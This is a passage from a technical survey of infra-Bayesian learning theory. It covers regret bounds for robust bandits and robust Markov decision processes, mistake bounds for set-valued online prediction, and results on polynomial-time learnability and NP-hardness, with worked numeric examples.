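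Conversely, if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm has power-law regret. To prove this, Appel and Kosoy have nature use, for each hypothesis, the permitted distributions closest to the forecast that makes the coefficient largest. If the coefficient is large, some hypotheses with high maximin values then look almost the same to the agent as that forecast. The agent can't collect enough evidence in $T$ rounds to tell which holds, so its regret is high on at least one.

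The upper and lower bounds don't match. Ignoring the cost of estimation and logarithms, they compare as follows.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | theorem doesn't apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/10}$ | $T^{0.95}$ | $T^{0.944}$ |

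For a coefficient that shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, this leaves a range from about 1,000 to about 32,000 over a million rounds. The classical lower bound is much tighter. But the gap closes as the coefficient shrinks more slowly, with both exponents approaching 1. The lower bound can therefore identify classes with no power-law rate, though it doesn't determine the best rate for the others.

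Appel and Kosoy describe their bounds as sufficient "to fully characterize power-law learnability". This holds for classes that have a good estimator. If the coefficient shrinks quickly but no known estimator has a small enough $\beta$, the theorems don't show whether the class is learnable. They also don't cover coefficients that shrink quickly at some scales and hardly at all at others.

A class that fails the test may still be learnable in the weaker sense that average regret goes to zero. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and $\beta$ stays small, the upper bound on regret per round is about $4/\ln T$. This bound goes to zero, but it is still 0.29 after a million rounds and 0.14 after a trillion.

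### Robust Markov decision processes

So far, each action has affected only one round. But in Appel and Kosoy's example of a robot that cooks and cleans around people, moving a pan now changes what the robot can do next. Fixed probabilities can describe the robot's own movements and most objects fairly well. The robot has only sets of probabilities for the people, whose behaviour may depend on what it did before.

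A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of actions with lasting effects. It has a set of states and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next reward and state. A *robust Markov decision process* (RMDP) replaces each distribution with a credal set, like the hypotheses with states in earlier sections. In most earlier research on learning in RMDPs, the agent is trained in a simulation, and each credal set is a ball around the simulated probabilities. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the agent learns directly from the environment in which nature makes its choices, and the credal sets can have any convex shape.

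The agent plays $T$ episodes of $m$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Here $S$ no longer stands for the generalized sine. The credal sets can differ from step to step, but each episode starts afresh, so no trap lasts longer than an episode. Appel and Kosoy also assume that under every hypothesis, nature can keep the expected reward for the rest of the episode at or below 1, whatever the agent does, so the maximin value of an episode is at most 1.

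To fit this into the framework of robust bandits, they treat a whole episode as one round. The bandit's action is a policy for the episode, and its outcome is the full record of states, actions and rewards. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{60}$, so a bound that grew with the square root of the number of arms would be useless.

The coefficient avoids this because policies share information. Two policies that take the same action in the same state at the same step face the same credal set there. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace the distance between whole records with a sum over steps. At each step, it measures how far the forecast of the next reward and state is from the hypothesis's credal set for the current state and action. With this distance, the coefficient is at most

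$$2\sqrt{2(mSA+1)}\;\varepsilon,$$

or about $57\,\varepsilon$ in the example.

The proof gives the agent a small bandit problem in each state at each step, and adds a bonus for states that are worth exploring. The bonus can be larger for states that the agent is less likely to reach under the forecast, since it will have few chances to learn about them. But these states also count for less in the average over the episode. The two effects cancel, so each of the $mS$ combinations of step and state adds an amount proportional to $A$.

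The forecasts and the policy depend on each other. Appel and Kosoy use a fixed-point theorem to show that some policy is consistent with the forecasts it produces. This policy chooses its action, possibly at random, based only on the step and state. In the comparable classical result, the agent had to randomise among several such policies.

The result depends on the maximin benchmark. In adversarial learning, where nature may switch between models, *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022) relates the best possible regret to the decision-estimation coefficient of the convex hull of the whole class. For ordinary Markov decision processes, this coefficient is exponentially larger than that of the class itself. Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is convex, but the class of hypotheses doesn't have to be.

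### Halfspaces in place of sets

Learnability requires an estimator as well as a small coefficient, and estimation is difficult for the class of all RMDPs. A convex set of distributions can have any number of corners and curved edges, so no finite list of numbers describes every such set. The class is therefore infinite-dimensional, and the estimate of $\beta$ as $d\log T$ doesn't apply.

Appel and Kosoy's solution is to learn a simpler class, which they call *partial halfspace* RMDPs. For each step and state, such a hypothesis recommends one action. It places no restriction on what happens after any other action. For the recommended action, it requires only that

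$$\mathbb E[\,r+f(s')\,]\;\ge\;c,$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $f$ assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, and $c$ is also between 0 and 1. The distributions that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is why the set is called a halfspace.

Suppose the best action in some state leads to room X with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and otherwise to room Y, with no immediate reward in either case. From X, the agent can guarantee 0.8 over the rest of the episode, and from Y it can guarantee 0.2. The action's worst-case value is therefore $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$. For the simpler hypothesis, we can set $f(X)=0.8$, $f(Y)=0.2$ and $c=0.5$. This hypothesis allows everything the original did, but it also allows the action to always lead to Y, provided the average immediate reward is 0.3.

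Every RMDP in the class has a simpler hypothesis of this kind, which Appel and Kosoy call its surrogate. The surrogate's sets are wider, so it is true whenever the original is. An agent that follows the recommendations can still guarantee the original maximin value, so low regret on the surrogate implies low regret on the original. One recommended action is enough because nature chooses after seeing the action, so the agent gains nothing by randomising.

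This is a case where wider sets make a class easier to learn. The surrogate discards everything about the environment except the guarantee the agent needs, and what remains fits into finitely many numbers. In the example with ten steps and ten states, a surrogate has 1,100 numbers and 100 recommended actions. (Inequalities were hard to learn in the linear bandits, but here the agent sees every state it reaches, and the number of states and actions is finite.)

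The estimator for surrogates is another market. Its bettors back single pieces of a hypothesis, such as one halfspace for one step, state and action, and a pessimist again limits overestimation. Its inaccuracy limit $\beta$ grows like $mS^2\log T$, apart from a smaller term. Combined with the coefficient, this gives a regret of order

$$m\sqrt{S^3A\,T},$$

up to logarithms, on every RMDP in the original class.

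### Comparison with the earlier rate

The best earlier bound was the one by Tian and colleagues, which is of order $m^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. They didn't limit the reward of an episode to 1, and this accounts for one factor of $m$. Without it, their rate is $m(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. The new rate grows more slowly with the number of episodes but faster with the number of states, and the two are equal when

$$T\;=\;S^7A.$$

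With ten states and four actions, that is $4\times10^7$ episodes. The table gives both rates per episode for this case with $m=10$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Episodes | Tian and colleagues, rescaled | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| $4\times10^7$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $10^9$ | 0.034 | 0.020 |

The new guarantee shows that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible, but with 20 states it improves on the older one only after about five billion episodes. The general lower bound doesn't show whether the factor $S^{3/2}$ is necessary, because it relies on the plain Hellinger distance and doesn't carry over to the modified one.

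The new algorithm also isn't computationally efficient. Even if the market rounded every number in a halfspace to the nearest tenth, ten states would require $11^{11}$ halfspaces, about 290 billion, for each combination of step, state and action. A polynomial-time algorithm with $\sqrt T$ regret already existed for a related kind of game, but it has to observe the opponent's actions. In an RMDP, the agent would have to see which distribution nature had chosen, which Appel and Kosoy consider unnatural. They left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ without this information.

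## Error bounds for prediction with set-valued rules

An agent in a robust bandit must learn what its outcomes have in common and choose actions with high reward, and a regret bound covers both tasks. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies the learning task alone, in a setting without probabilities or rewards. In each round, the learner sees an input, makes a prediction, and then sees a label. A hypothesis is a rule that gives each input a set of allowed labels, and the label shown can be any that the true rule allows.

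One of Kosoy's examples is compressing a file written in an unknown programming language. The input is the text so far, and the label is the next character. If a Python file starts with "2=", the next character must be another "=", but after "2==" the grammar allows many different characters, and the programmer chooses among them. Kosoy argues that the probability of each character may be much harder to learn than the set of possible characters, and that it isn't clear what such probabilities mean when the process that produces the text keeps changing.

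### When a prediction counts as a mistake

The learner predicts a set of labels too. If the input is $x$, the true rule is $h^*$, the prediction is $\alpha$ and the label turns out to be $y$, the prediction is correct when

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

The learner makes an *overconfidence* mistake when its prediction leaves out $y$, and an *underconfidence* mistake when its prediction includes a label the true rule forbids. If underconfidence didn't count as a mistake, the learner could avoid all mistakes by always predicting every label. The prediction doesn't have to equal $h^*(x)$, because nature may never produce some of the allowed labels, and the learner couldn't then discover them.

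Suppose a building has three doors, a, b and c. One has a jammed lock and never opens. The other two switch unpredictably between locked and open. Under rule A, door a is the jammed one. Under rules B and C, it is door b and door c respectively. The input is the door someone tries, and the label is "locked" or "open". Here are four rounds, where "either" means the learner predicts both labels.

| Round | Door | Prediction | Result | If B is true | If C is true |
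|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | locked | open | overconfident | overconfident |
| 2 | b | either | locked | underconfident | correct |
| 3 | b | locked | locked | correct | correct |
| 4 | c | either | locked | correct | underconfident |

The first round rules out A. By the end the learner has made two mistakes under either remaining rule, but it can't tell whether the second came in round 2 or round 4. Nature can now force a third mistake at door b. If the learner predicts "locked", the door opens and C is true. If it predicts "either", the door stays locked and B may be true.

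The learner would have done better to predict "locked" for each door until it saw that door open. Each mistake would then eliminate a rule, so the learner would make at most two mistakes. With 1,000 doors, it would make at most 999 this way, and no strategy guarantees fewer over a million rounds. Kosoy proves that for any finite class of N rules, some strategy makes at most N − 1 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where each rule allows one label per input, a learner with 1,000 rules never has to make more than nine mistakes.

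### Three hotels

Let $M(N)$ be the smallest bound a learner can guarantee on its number of mistakes over $N$ rounds, whichever rule in the class is true. Kosoy proves that with finitely many labels, $M(N)$ stays below a constant, grows like $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors, or equals $N$. Three examples, each about a hotel with infinitely many doors, illustrate the three cases.

In the first hotel, every door is jammed except one, which may be locked or open. The learner predicts "locked" everywhere until a door opens, and makes at most one mistake.

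In the second hotel, exactly one door is jammed. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds. Nature starts at the first door and keeps it locked as long as the learner predicts "either". When the learner predicts "locked", the door opens and nature moves on to the next one. If the learner predicts "either" 100 times at the same door, that door may be the jammed one, in which case all 100 predictions are mistakes. Otherwise nature needs at most 100 rounds per door, so it gets through 100 doors, and the learner makes an overconfidence mistake at each.

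The learner can limit its mistakes to about twice that number. It predicts "either" at each door until it has found that door locked 100 times and never open, and then predicts "locked". It makes at most 100 mistakes at the jammed door. Nature must use 100 rounds at a working door before each overconfidence mistake, so there are at most 99 of these. In general the total is of order $\sqrt N$, so the share of rounds with a mistake goes to zero as $N$ grows.

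In the third hotel, any finite number of doors may be jammed. Nature uses a new door in every round. If the learner predicts "locked", the door opens, and if it predicts "either", the door is jammed. The learner is wrong in every round, and what it sees at one door doesn't help it predict the next.

### The trees that decide the case

Two quantities determine which case applies. The first is the *Littlestone dimension*, the standard measure of difficulty in online learning. Consider a series of questions, each with two possible answers and each chosen in light of the earlier answers. The dimension is the largest number of questions for which every sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. For set-valued rules, Kosoy treats the whole allowed set as the answer. The dimension is then the number of mistakes the learner would have to make if it saw the whole set after each round.

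The second is the *ambiguous Littlestone dimension*, which takes into account that the learner sees only one label. It describes nature's strategy as a tree in which each branching point has an input and each branch has a label that nature might show. At each point, nature takes a branch whose label the learner's prediction left out. If the prediction includes the labels on all the branches, nature takes the one branch reserved for that case. Every path ends at a rule that allows all the labels along it.

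A step along an unreserved branch is an overconfidence mistake. A step along the reserved branch is an underconfidence mistake if the final rule forbids one of the other labels at that point. The ambiguous dimension is the largest number of mistakes that such a tree can force on every path. For trees at most $N$ steps deep, this number is exactly $M(N)$.

| Hotel | Littlestone dimension | Ambiguous dimension | Mistakes in $N$ rounds |
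|---|---|---|---|
| One door works | 1 | 1 | at most 1 |
| One door is jammed | 1 | infinite | about $\sqrt N$ |
| Finitely many are jammed | infinite | infinite | $N$ |

The number of forced mistakes can't grow at a rate between a constant and $\sqrt N$, such as $\log N$, because any tree that forces $m^2$ mistakes contains a smaller one that forces $m$ mistakes within $m^2$ rounds. Letting the learner randomise doesn't change the three cases, because it can reduce the number of mistakes only by a factor that doesn't depend on $N$.

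All three hotels have a countably infinite number of rules, and each rule assigns every door either {locked} or {locked, open}. The covering numbers from the last section are also infinite for all three. The hotels differ in how their rules assign these two sets to the doors.

The second hotel is difficult because its two sets overlap. "Locked" belongs to both, so a locked door doesn't show which set applies. If the learner saw the whole set each time, it would make at most one mistake. But overlap alone can raise the number of mistakes from a constant to at most about $\sqrt N$, so the share of rounds with mistakes still approaches zero as $N$ grows. The third hotel is unlearnable even if the learner sees the whole set, because its doors are too weakly related to one another.

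### A learner that gives weight to its own mistakes

Kosoy's general method for the $\sqrt N$ case gives each rule a weight of $\mu^m$, where $\mu$ is slightly above 1 and $m$ is the number of underconfidence mistakes the learner has made so far if that rule is true. The learner drops any rule that an observation contradicts. It includes a label in its prediction only if the rules that allow the label carry a large enough share of the total weight.

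Suppose one of 1,000 doors is jammed and $\mu=1.1$, so the required share is 11/12. At first, rules with 99.9 per cent of the weight allow any given door to open, so the learner predicts "either". Each time it finds the same door locked, the weight of the rule that this door is jammed rises by 10 per cent. After 48 such observations, that rule has a weight of about 97, against 999 for all the others combined. This is more than a twelfth of the total, so the learner switches to "locked".

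The learner can make only a limited number of mistakes because the total weight can't grow fast. If the learner leaves out the label that appears, it drops all the rules that forbid this label, and these held more than a twelfth of the weight. If it includes too many labels, only the rules that forbid one of them gain weight, and these hold a small share. If the learner made too many mistakes under a true rule, that rule would weigh more than all the rules together, which is impossible.

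For a finite class $\mathcal H$, the resulting bound is

$$M(N)\;\le\;C\,D\,\sqrt{N\log|\mathcal H|},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $D$ measures how many labels it takes to pin down an allowed set. For instance, if the labels are numbers and every allowed set is a range, the two ends are enough and $D=2$, however wide the ranges are. For an infinite class with finite Littlestone dimension $L$, a similar bound holds with $\log|\mathcal H|$ replaced by $L$ times a logarithmic factor. Width therefore has little direct effect on this bound.

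### Apple tasting

The same three cases appeared earlier in a problem called *apple tasting*, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long first studied. A learner sees a series of apples and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one. The learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Spam filters have a similar problem, because users rarely check the messages a filter removes.

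Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, showed that the best possible number of mistakes over $T$ apples is constant, of order $\sqrt T$ or of order $T$. With full feedback, only constant and order $T$ are possible. Their examples include versions of the first two hotels. If exactly one variety of apple is rotten, the learner tastes every apple until it finds that variety, and makes one mistake. If exactly one variety among infinitely many is good, mistakes grow like $\sqrt T$. The ordinary Littlestone dimension is 1 in both cases.

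Kosoy explains the match by translating between the two problems. A good apple allows only the label "good", and a rotten one allows both "good" and "rotten". Tasting corresponds to predicting "good", and discarding corresponds to predicting both labels. When the learner discards an apple, nature can always show "good", which both sets allow, so the learner learns nothing. For deterministic learners, the lowest possible number of mistakes is exactly the same in both problems, for every class and every number of rounds.

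The rates depend on who chooses the order of the inputs. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which input to classify next. They found a fourth possible rate, where the number of mistakes grows without limit but no faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs.

### Guessing any allowed label

A learner that needs only one acceptable answer has an easier task. Joshi, Li and colleagues (*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, 2025) consider questions with many correct answers, such as a mathematics problem with many valid proofs. The learner gives one answer and then sees a correct one, without being told whether its own was correct. For a finite class $\mathcal H$ of rules, it can still limit its mistakes to $\log_2|\mathcal H|$, which means at most nine for 1,000 rules.

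To achieve this bound, the learner starts each rule with weight 1 and gives the answer allowed by the greatest total weight of rules. When it sees a correct answer, it drops the rules that forbid that answer, then doubles the weight of every remaining rule that forbids the answer it gave. The rules allowing its answer had at least as much weight as those allowing the correct answer it saw, so it drops at least as much weight as it adds. The total therefore never exceeds $|\mathcal H|$. The true rule's weight doubles with every mistake, so the learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal H|$ mistakes. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) applies this bound to text generation.

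Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) extend the theory to infinite classes in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*. They show that a learner can avoid mistakes entirely if and only if every input has some label that all the rules allow. All three hotels satisfy this condition, because "locked" is always allowed. In the third hotel, a learner that has to name one possibility therefore makes no mistakes, although a learner that has to describe what is possible makes one in every round.

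These guarantees assume that some rule in the class is true. Without that assumption, regret can grow linearly in the number of rounds $T$. Pour and colleagues show this with three labels, a single input, and three rules that each forbid a different label. Nature shows a label at random in each round. Suppose the learner guesses 3 most often. Nature then makes the allowed set {1, 2} whenever it shows 1 or 2, and {3} whenever it shows 3. The rule that allows {1, 2} is wrong in about a third of the rounds, and the learner is wrong in at least four ninths of them, so its regret against that rule is at least $T/9$. If the learner saw the whole allowed set after each round, instead of just one label, it could keep its regret below 1.6 for any $T$.

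With an added rule that allows all three labels, the class would again contain a true rule, but every guess is correct under that rule, so the guarantee would hold whatever the learner guessed. For set-valued predictions, Kosoy leaves open the case where the class contains no true rule, and reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods don't work there.

### From prediction to action

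Kosoy and Pathak describe robust bandits as the bandit version of guessing an allowed label. In both, the learner competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will pick. But the number of prediction mistakes can't be converted into regret, or regret into a number of mistakes.

Suppose a guest in the third hotel picks a door each round and earns 1 if it opens. This decision problem is trivial, although prediction is as hard as possible. Even a working door may stay locked forever, so the maximin value is 0 under every rule, and the guest has no regret whatever they do.

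In the Heaven-or-Hell example, a learner that only watches what happens after X and Y makes at most one mistake before it knows which of the two environments it is in, but a single mistake can lose an agent that has to choose between X and Y all its future reward. A mistake bound counts every error equally and assumes that the learner's predictions don't affect the inputs it will see later.

Sets of labels also discard the probabilities that a cautious agent may need. In the wait-or-act problem, the agent acts if the chance of success lies in [0.6, 0.9]. A set-valued rule can only output the set {success, failure}, which is also what it would output for the interval [0.01, 0.9]. The worst case is then certain failure, so the agent waits. One of Kosoy's questions for further work is a version in which each rule predicts a set of probability distributions.

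## Which hypothesis classes can be learned in polynomial time

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses over the rounds of play, but not how much computation it needs to choose each action. A policy with very low regret may therefore be too slow to use. This matters more than usual in infra-Bayesianism, because the theory starts from the fact that an agent has less computing power than the world around it.

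Some problems can be learned with low regret, but no algorithm can do so in polynomial time. *Online Sparse Linear Regression* (Foster, Kale and Karloff, 2016) studies problems like that of a doctor who must predict each patient's diagnosis but can order only a few of the possible tests. Regret measures how much worse the doctor's predictions are than those of the best fixed linear formula that uses $k$ tests. If the doctor may order at least two more tests than the formula uses, one algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ patients, but it keeps separate statistics for every set of $k$ tests. With 100 possible tests and $k=10$, there are about 17 trillion such sets.

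Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per patient has regret of order $T^a$ for some $a < 1$, unless NP is contained in BPP. *Polynomial time* means the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and BPP is the class that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Few computer scientists expect BPP to contain all of NP. The doctor's problem is therefore statistically learnable, since the data are sufficient, but probably not learnable in polynomial time.

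### What counts as an efficient learner

Kosoy and Pathak study the same distinction for robust bandits. They consider a family of problems, each described by parameters $\phi$ that the learner knows, such as the dimensions, the possible arms and the reward function. Let $|\phi|$ be the length of this description. A learner is *computationally efficient* if it chooses each arm in time polynomial in $|\phi|$ and $T$, and if

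$$R_T\;\le\;P(|\phi|)\;T^{\,1-\alpha}$$

for some polynomial $P$ and some fixed $\alpha>0$.

If the definition required only that $R_T/T$ go to zero, a learner could meet it by stalling. Suppose its learning algorithm needs $2^{|\phi|}$ steps. The learner could pull an arbitrary arm for the first $2^{|\phi|}$ rounds (about $10^{15}$ when $|\phi|=50$) and only then start the algorithm. By then $T$ is at least $2^{|\phi|}$, so the computation counts as polynomial in $T$, and the wasted rounds become a negligible share as $T$ grows.

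The inequality rules out this trick. After $2^{|\phi|}$ rounds, the stalling learner may have lost a fixed amount in every round, but the bound limits total regret to a fraction of $T$ that shrinks as $|\phi|$ grows. An efficient learner must bring its average regret below any level $\varepsilon$ within $(P(|\phi|)/\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}$ rounds, which is polynomial in the size of the problem.

### Parallel slices of a ball

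The case that Kosoy and Pathak solve is a restricted form of the bandits with linear constraints. The arms form a Euclidean ball, and so do the outcomes. The reward is linear, $r(x,y)=a\cdot x+b\cdot y$. A hypothesis permits the mean outcome $y$ for arm $x$ if

$$Cy+Bx+d=0,$$

where the learner doesn't know the matrices $B$ and $C$ or the vector $d$. Since $C$ is the same for every arm, changing the arm slides the set of permitted means without turning it, so the sets are parallel slices of the outcome ball. The slices must also stay away from tangency to the ball, so the tangency parameter $S$ has a fixed minimum. The description of the problem must be at least $1/S$ long, so a problem with nearly tangent slices counts as a large one.

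The earlier disc example, where the reward is the mean's horizontal position, fits if the arm controls the mean's height. At height 0 the worst reward is $-1$, and at height 0.8 it is $-0.6$. The agent therefore has to learn which arms move the height furthest from 0.

### Playing in blocks

Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simple learner with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. It combines the arm and the outcome into one vector, $w=(1,x,y)$. The equations are linear in $w$, so all the permitted combinations lie in one subspace. If the learner could see the exact mean that nature chose each time, every new direction would add a dimension to the known part of this subspace, so there could be at most $q$ new directions, where $q$ is the number of coordinates of $w$.

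But outcomes are noisy, so no observation can establish a whole direction for certain. The learner instead maintains an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has observed and short in the others. It divides the game into blocks of $n$ rounds and plays a single arm throughout each block:

1. For each arm, it finds the outcomes $y$ for which $(1,x,y)$ lies in the ellipsoid. These are its current guess at what nature can do.
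2. If some arm has no such outcome, it plays that arm to learn about it. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the best worst-case reward over the guessed outcomes.
3. At the end of the block, it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid in that direction.

The guess tends to leave out some of nature's options, so the learner tends to overrate its arms. This optimism has the same benefit as IUCB's. If the average outcome stays inside the ellipsoid, the reward is at most about $1/\sqrt n$ per round below the benchmark. If the average falls outside, the learner may have lost a fixed amount in each of the $n$ rounds, but the ellipsoid's volume grows by at least a constant factor. Such growth can happen only about $q\log n$ times.

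Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total regret is $n+T/\sqrt n$, which is smallest at $n=T^{2/3}$. With a million rounds, this gives 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds each.

### Ending a block early

The simple learner runs every block to the end, even one that goes badly. If an arm loses 0.5 a round, the learner loses 5,000 over a block of 10,000 rounds, even if the first 20 outcomes already show that something is wrong.

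The improved learner checks after every round. It keeps a matrix $V$ that starts as the identity, and after a block of $n$ rounds with average vector $\bar w$ it adds $n\,\bar w\bar w^{\mathsf T}$. The unfamiliarity of an outcome is

$$p(x,y)=w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w,$$

which is small if the learner has often seen similar combinations of arm and outcome. A block ends as soon as $n\,p(x,\bar y)$ reaches 1, where $\bar y$ is the average outcome so far. An average with unfamiliarity 0.05 ends the block after 20 rounds, which limits the loss in the example to 10. If the unfamiliarity is 0.0001, the block can last 10,000 rounds.

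If an arm always produces the same average and the squared length of $w$ is 2, the block lengths are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so 20 blocks cover a million rounds. In general, each completed block at least doubles the determinant of $V$, which limits the number of blocks to about $q\log T$.

The learner also scores its arms differently. The ellipsoid was a hard boundary, and the simple learner ignored every outcome beyond it. The improved learner considers every outcome in the ball $D$ but adds a penalty for unfamiliar ones:

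$$U(x)=\min_{y\in D}\big[\,r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\,\big].$$

It plays the arm with the highest $U$. An unfamiliar outcome can still lower an arm's score, but only if its reward is low enough to outweigh the penalty.

With high probability, an outcome's reward can fall below an arm's true guarantee by at most $c\sqrt p$, where $c$ depends on the dimensions and on $S$. For any $p$, this is at most $\lambda p+c^2/(4\lambda)$. Each arm's score is therefore at most $c^2/(4\lambda)$ below its true guarantee, and the score of the arm the learner plays is at most that far below the maximin value $V^*$. Since the score is a minimum over all outcomes, it is also no higher than $r(x,\bar y)+\lambda p(x,\bar y)$. Combining the two gives

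$$V^*-r(x,\bar y)\;\le\;\lambda\,p(x,\bar y)+\frac{c^2}{4\lambda}.$$

Over a block of $n$ rounds, the first term adds up to $\lambda n\,p(x,\bar y)$, which the stopping rule keeps below $4\lambda$. There are about $q\log T$ blocks, so the total regret is of order $\lambda\log T+T/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt T$ makes this of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for ordinary linear bandits also applies here, so no learner can improve on this rate.

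The constants in the proven bound are large. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes, rewards between $-1$ and $1$, and the best possible tangency parameter, $S=1$, the bound falls below the trivial loss of 2 per round only after about 200 billion rounds. The learner may do much better than the bound guarantees, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

They report that they proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, with language models helping to find relevant literature. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to $\sqrt T$. Language models also drafted the appendix proofs from the authors' notes, and the authors revised the drafts over several rounds.

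### How the learner finds its arm

All this assumes the learner can find the arm with the highest score. There are infinitely many arms, and each score is a minimum over infinitely many outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn this maximum of minimums into a single maximum.

The penalty is quadratic, and a quadratic can be written as the highest of many linear functions. For a single number $w$,

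$$\lambda w^2=\max_z\Big(zw-\frac{z^2}{4\lambda}\Big).$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $w=3$, for example, the maximum is at $z=6$ and equals $18-9=9$. The same identity works for vectors, with $z^{\mathsf T}Vz$ in place of $z^2$. A minimax theorem then allows the learner to minimise over outcomes before it maximises over $z$. For a fixed $z$, the outcome appears only in a linear function, whose minimum over a ball has a simple formula. If $z$ has parts $z_0$, $z_X$ and $z_D$ that match the three parts of $(1,x,y)$, and both balls have radius 1 and are centred at the origin, the learner has to maximise

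$$a\cdot x+z_0+z_X\cdot x-\lVert b+z_D\rVert-\frac{z^{\mathsf T}Vz}{4\lambda}$$

over $x$ and $z$ together.

Because of the product $z_X\cdot x$, this function can have several separate peaks, so climbing uphill from an arbitrary starting point may not reach the highest one. But after one more substitution, the objective and constraints are all quadratic, and there are only six constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014) shows how to solve such problems in polynomial time to any desired accuracy if the number of constraints is fixed and at least one of them confines the variables to an ellipsoid. An accuracy of $1/T$ is enough here, since it adds at most 1 to the total regret.

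The balls matter because one quadratic inequality describes a ball in any number of dimensions, while a cube in $n$ dimensions needs $2n$ linear ones. Bienstock points out that minimising a quadratic function over a ball is easy but becomes NP-hard if one adds an arbitrary collection of linear constraints. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

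### When even planning is hard

Planning means finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. An efficient learner can also be used to plan, by running it in a simulation that always returns the worst outcome the hypothesis permits and then taking the arm it chose in a randomly selected round. If the simulation is long enough, average regret is low, so this arm is nearly optimal with probability at least 2/3. The regret condition in the definition of efficiency ensures that polynomially many rounds are enough. So if planning is NP-hard, no efficient learner exists unless BPP contains NP. Kosoy and Pathak use this argument to show that three small changes to their setting make learning hard.

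**Arms in a polytope.** Suppose $m$ pairs among $n$ people don't get along. Splitting the people into two groups that separate as many of these pairs as possible is MAX-CUT, a standard NP-hard problem. Let an arm assign each person a number between $-1$ and $1$, so that the arms form a cube, which is a polytope (a shape with flat sides). For each of the $m$ pairs, the hypothesis fixes one coordinate of the mean outcome at the difference between their two numbers, divided by $4m$. The reward is another coordinate, which nature chooses. If the vector of fixed coordinates has length $L$, the worst reward is $-\sqrt{1-L^2}$, as in the disc.

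The best arm therefore maximizes the sum of the squared differences. That sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every number is $-1$ or 1 and each separated pair contributes 4, so finding the best arm means finding the best split. With 50 people, the cube has only 100 sides but about $10^{15}$ corners. If the arms formed a ball, the learner could find the best one with a standard eigenvector calculation.

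Flat sides are not a problem if the arm set has few corners. A simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle, has only $n+1$ corners in $n$ dimensions. If the outcomes still form a ball, an arm inside the simplex is never better than a random choice among its corners, so the learner can run Exp3 on the corners. Exp3 only updates one probability per arm and never solves a planning problem. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) reduces the work per round from order $k$ for $k$ arms to order $\log k$ by storing the arms in a binary tree. The cube has $2^n$ corners, so Exp3's regret there would grow like the square root of $2^n$.

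When there are finitely many outcomes, their probabilities form a simplex, as in the triangle and traffic-light examples. This natural case is already hard when the arms form a ball. The proof uses MAX-CUT again, now with two outcomes for each person and one left over. For each person, the hypothesis fixes the difference between the probabilities of their two outcomes at a value that depends on the arm. The reward is the total probability of the paired outcomes. Nature minimises the reward by giving one outcome in each pair a probability of 0, so the guarantee is the sum of the absolute values of the differences. To maximise this sum, the agent has to choose which differences are positive and which are negative, which again splits the people into two groups. The number of outcomes grows with the number of people, so the proof doesn't show that a problem with three or four outcomes is hard.

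**Trilinear constraints.** In the tractable case, the arm changes only the constant terms in the constraints on the outcome. In the *trilinear* case, the coefficients of the outcome can also depend on the arm, and the constraints are linear in the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome separately. Kosoy's general theory allows this. The traffic light example has this form because the chance that a red light causes a delay depends on the route and multiplies the probability of red.

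With trilinear constraints, planning is hard even if arms and outcomes both form balls. One group of equations can make some outcome coordinates proportional to the arm's coordinates. A second group can multiply these by the arm's coordinates, and a third can do so again, so that the reward becomes a sum of products of three arm coordinates. Kosoy and Pathak choose the products so that the highest possible reward determines the size of the largest clique in a graph, which is NP-hard to find. Each arm here has exactly one permitted mean, which is the same under every hypothesis, so Nature cannot influence the expected reward and the agent has nothing to learn. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from the width of the credal sets or the size of the class.

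### Easy to plan, hard to learn

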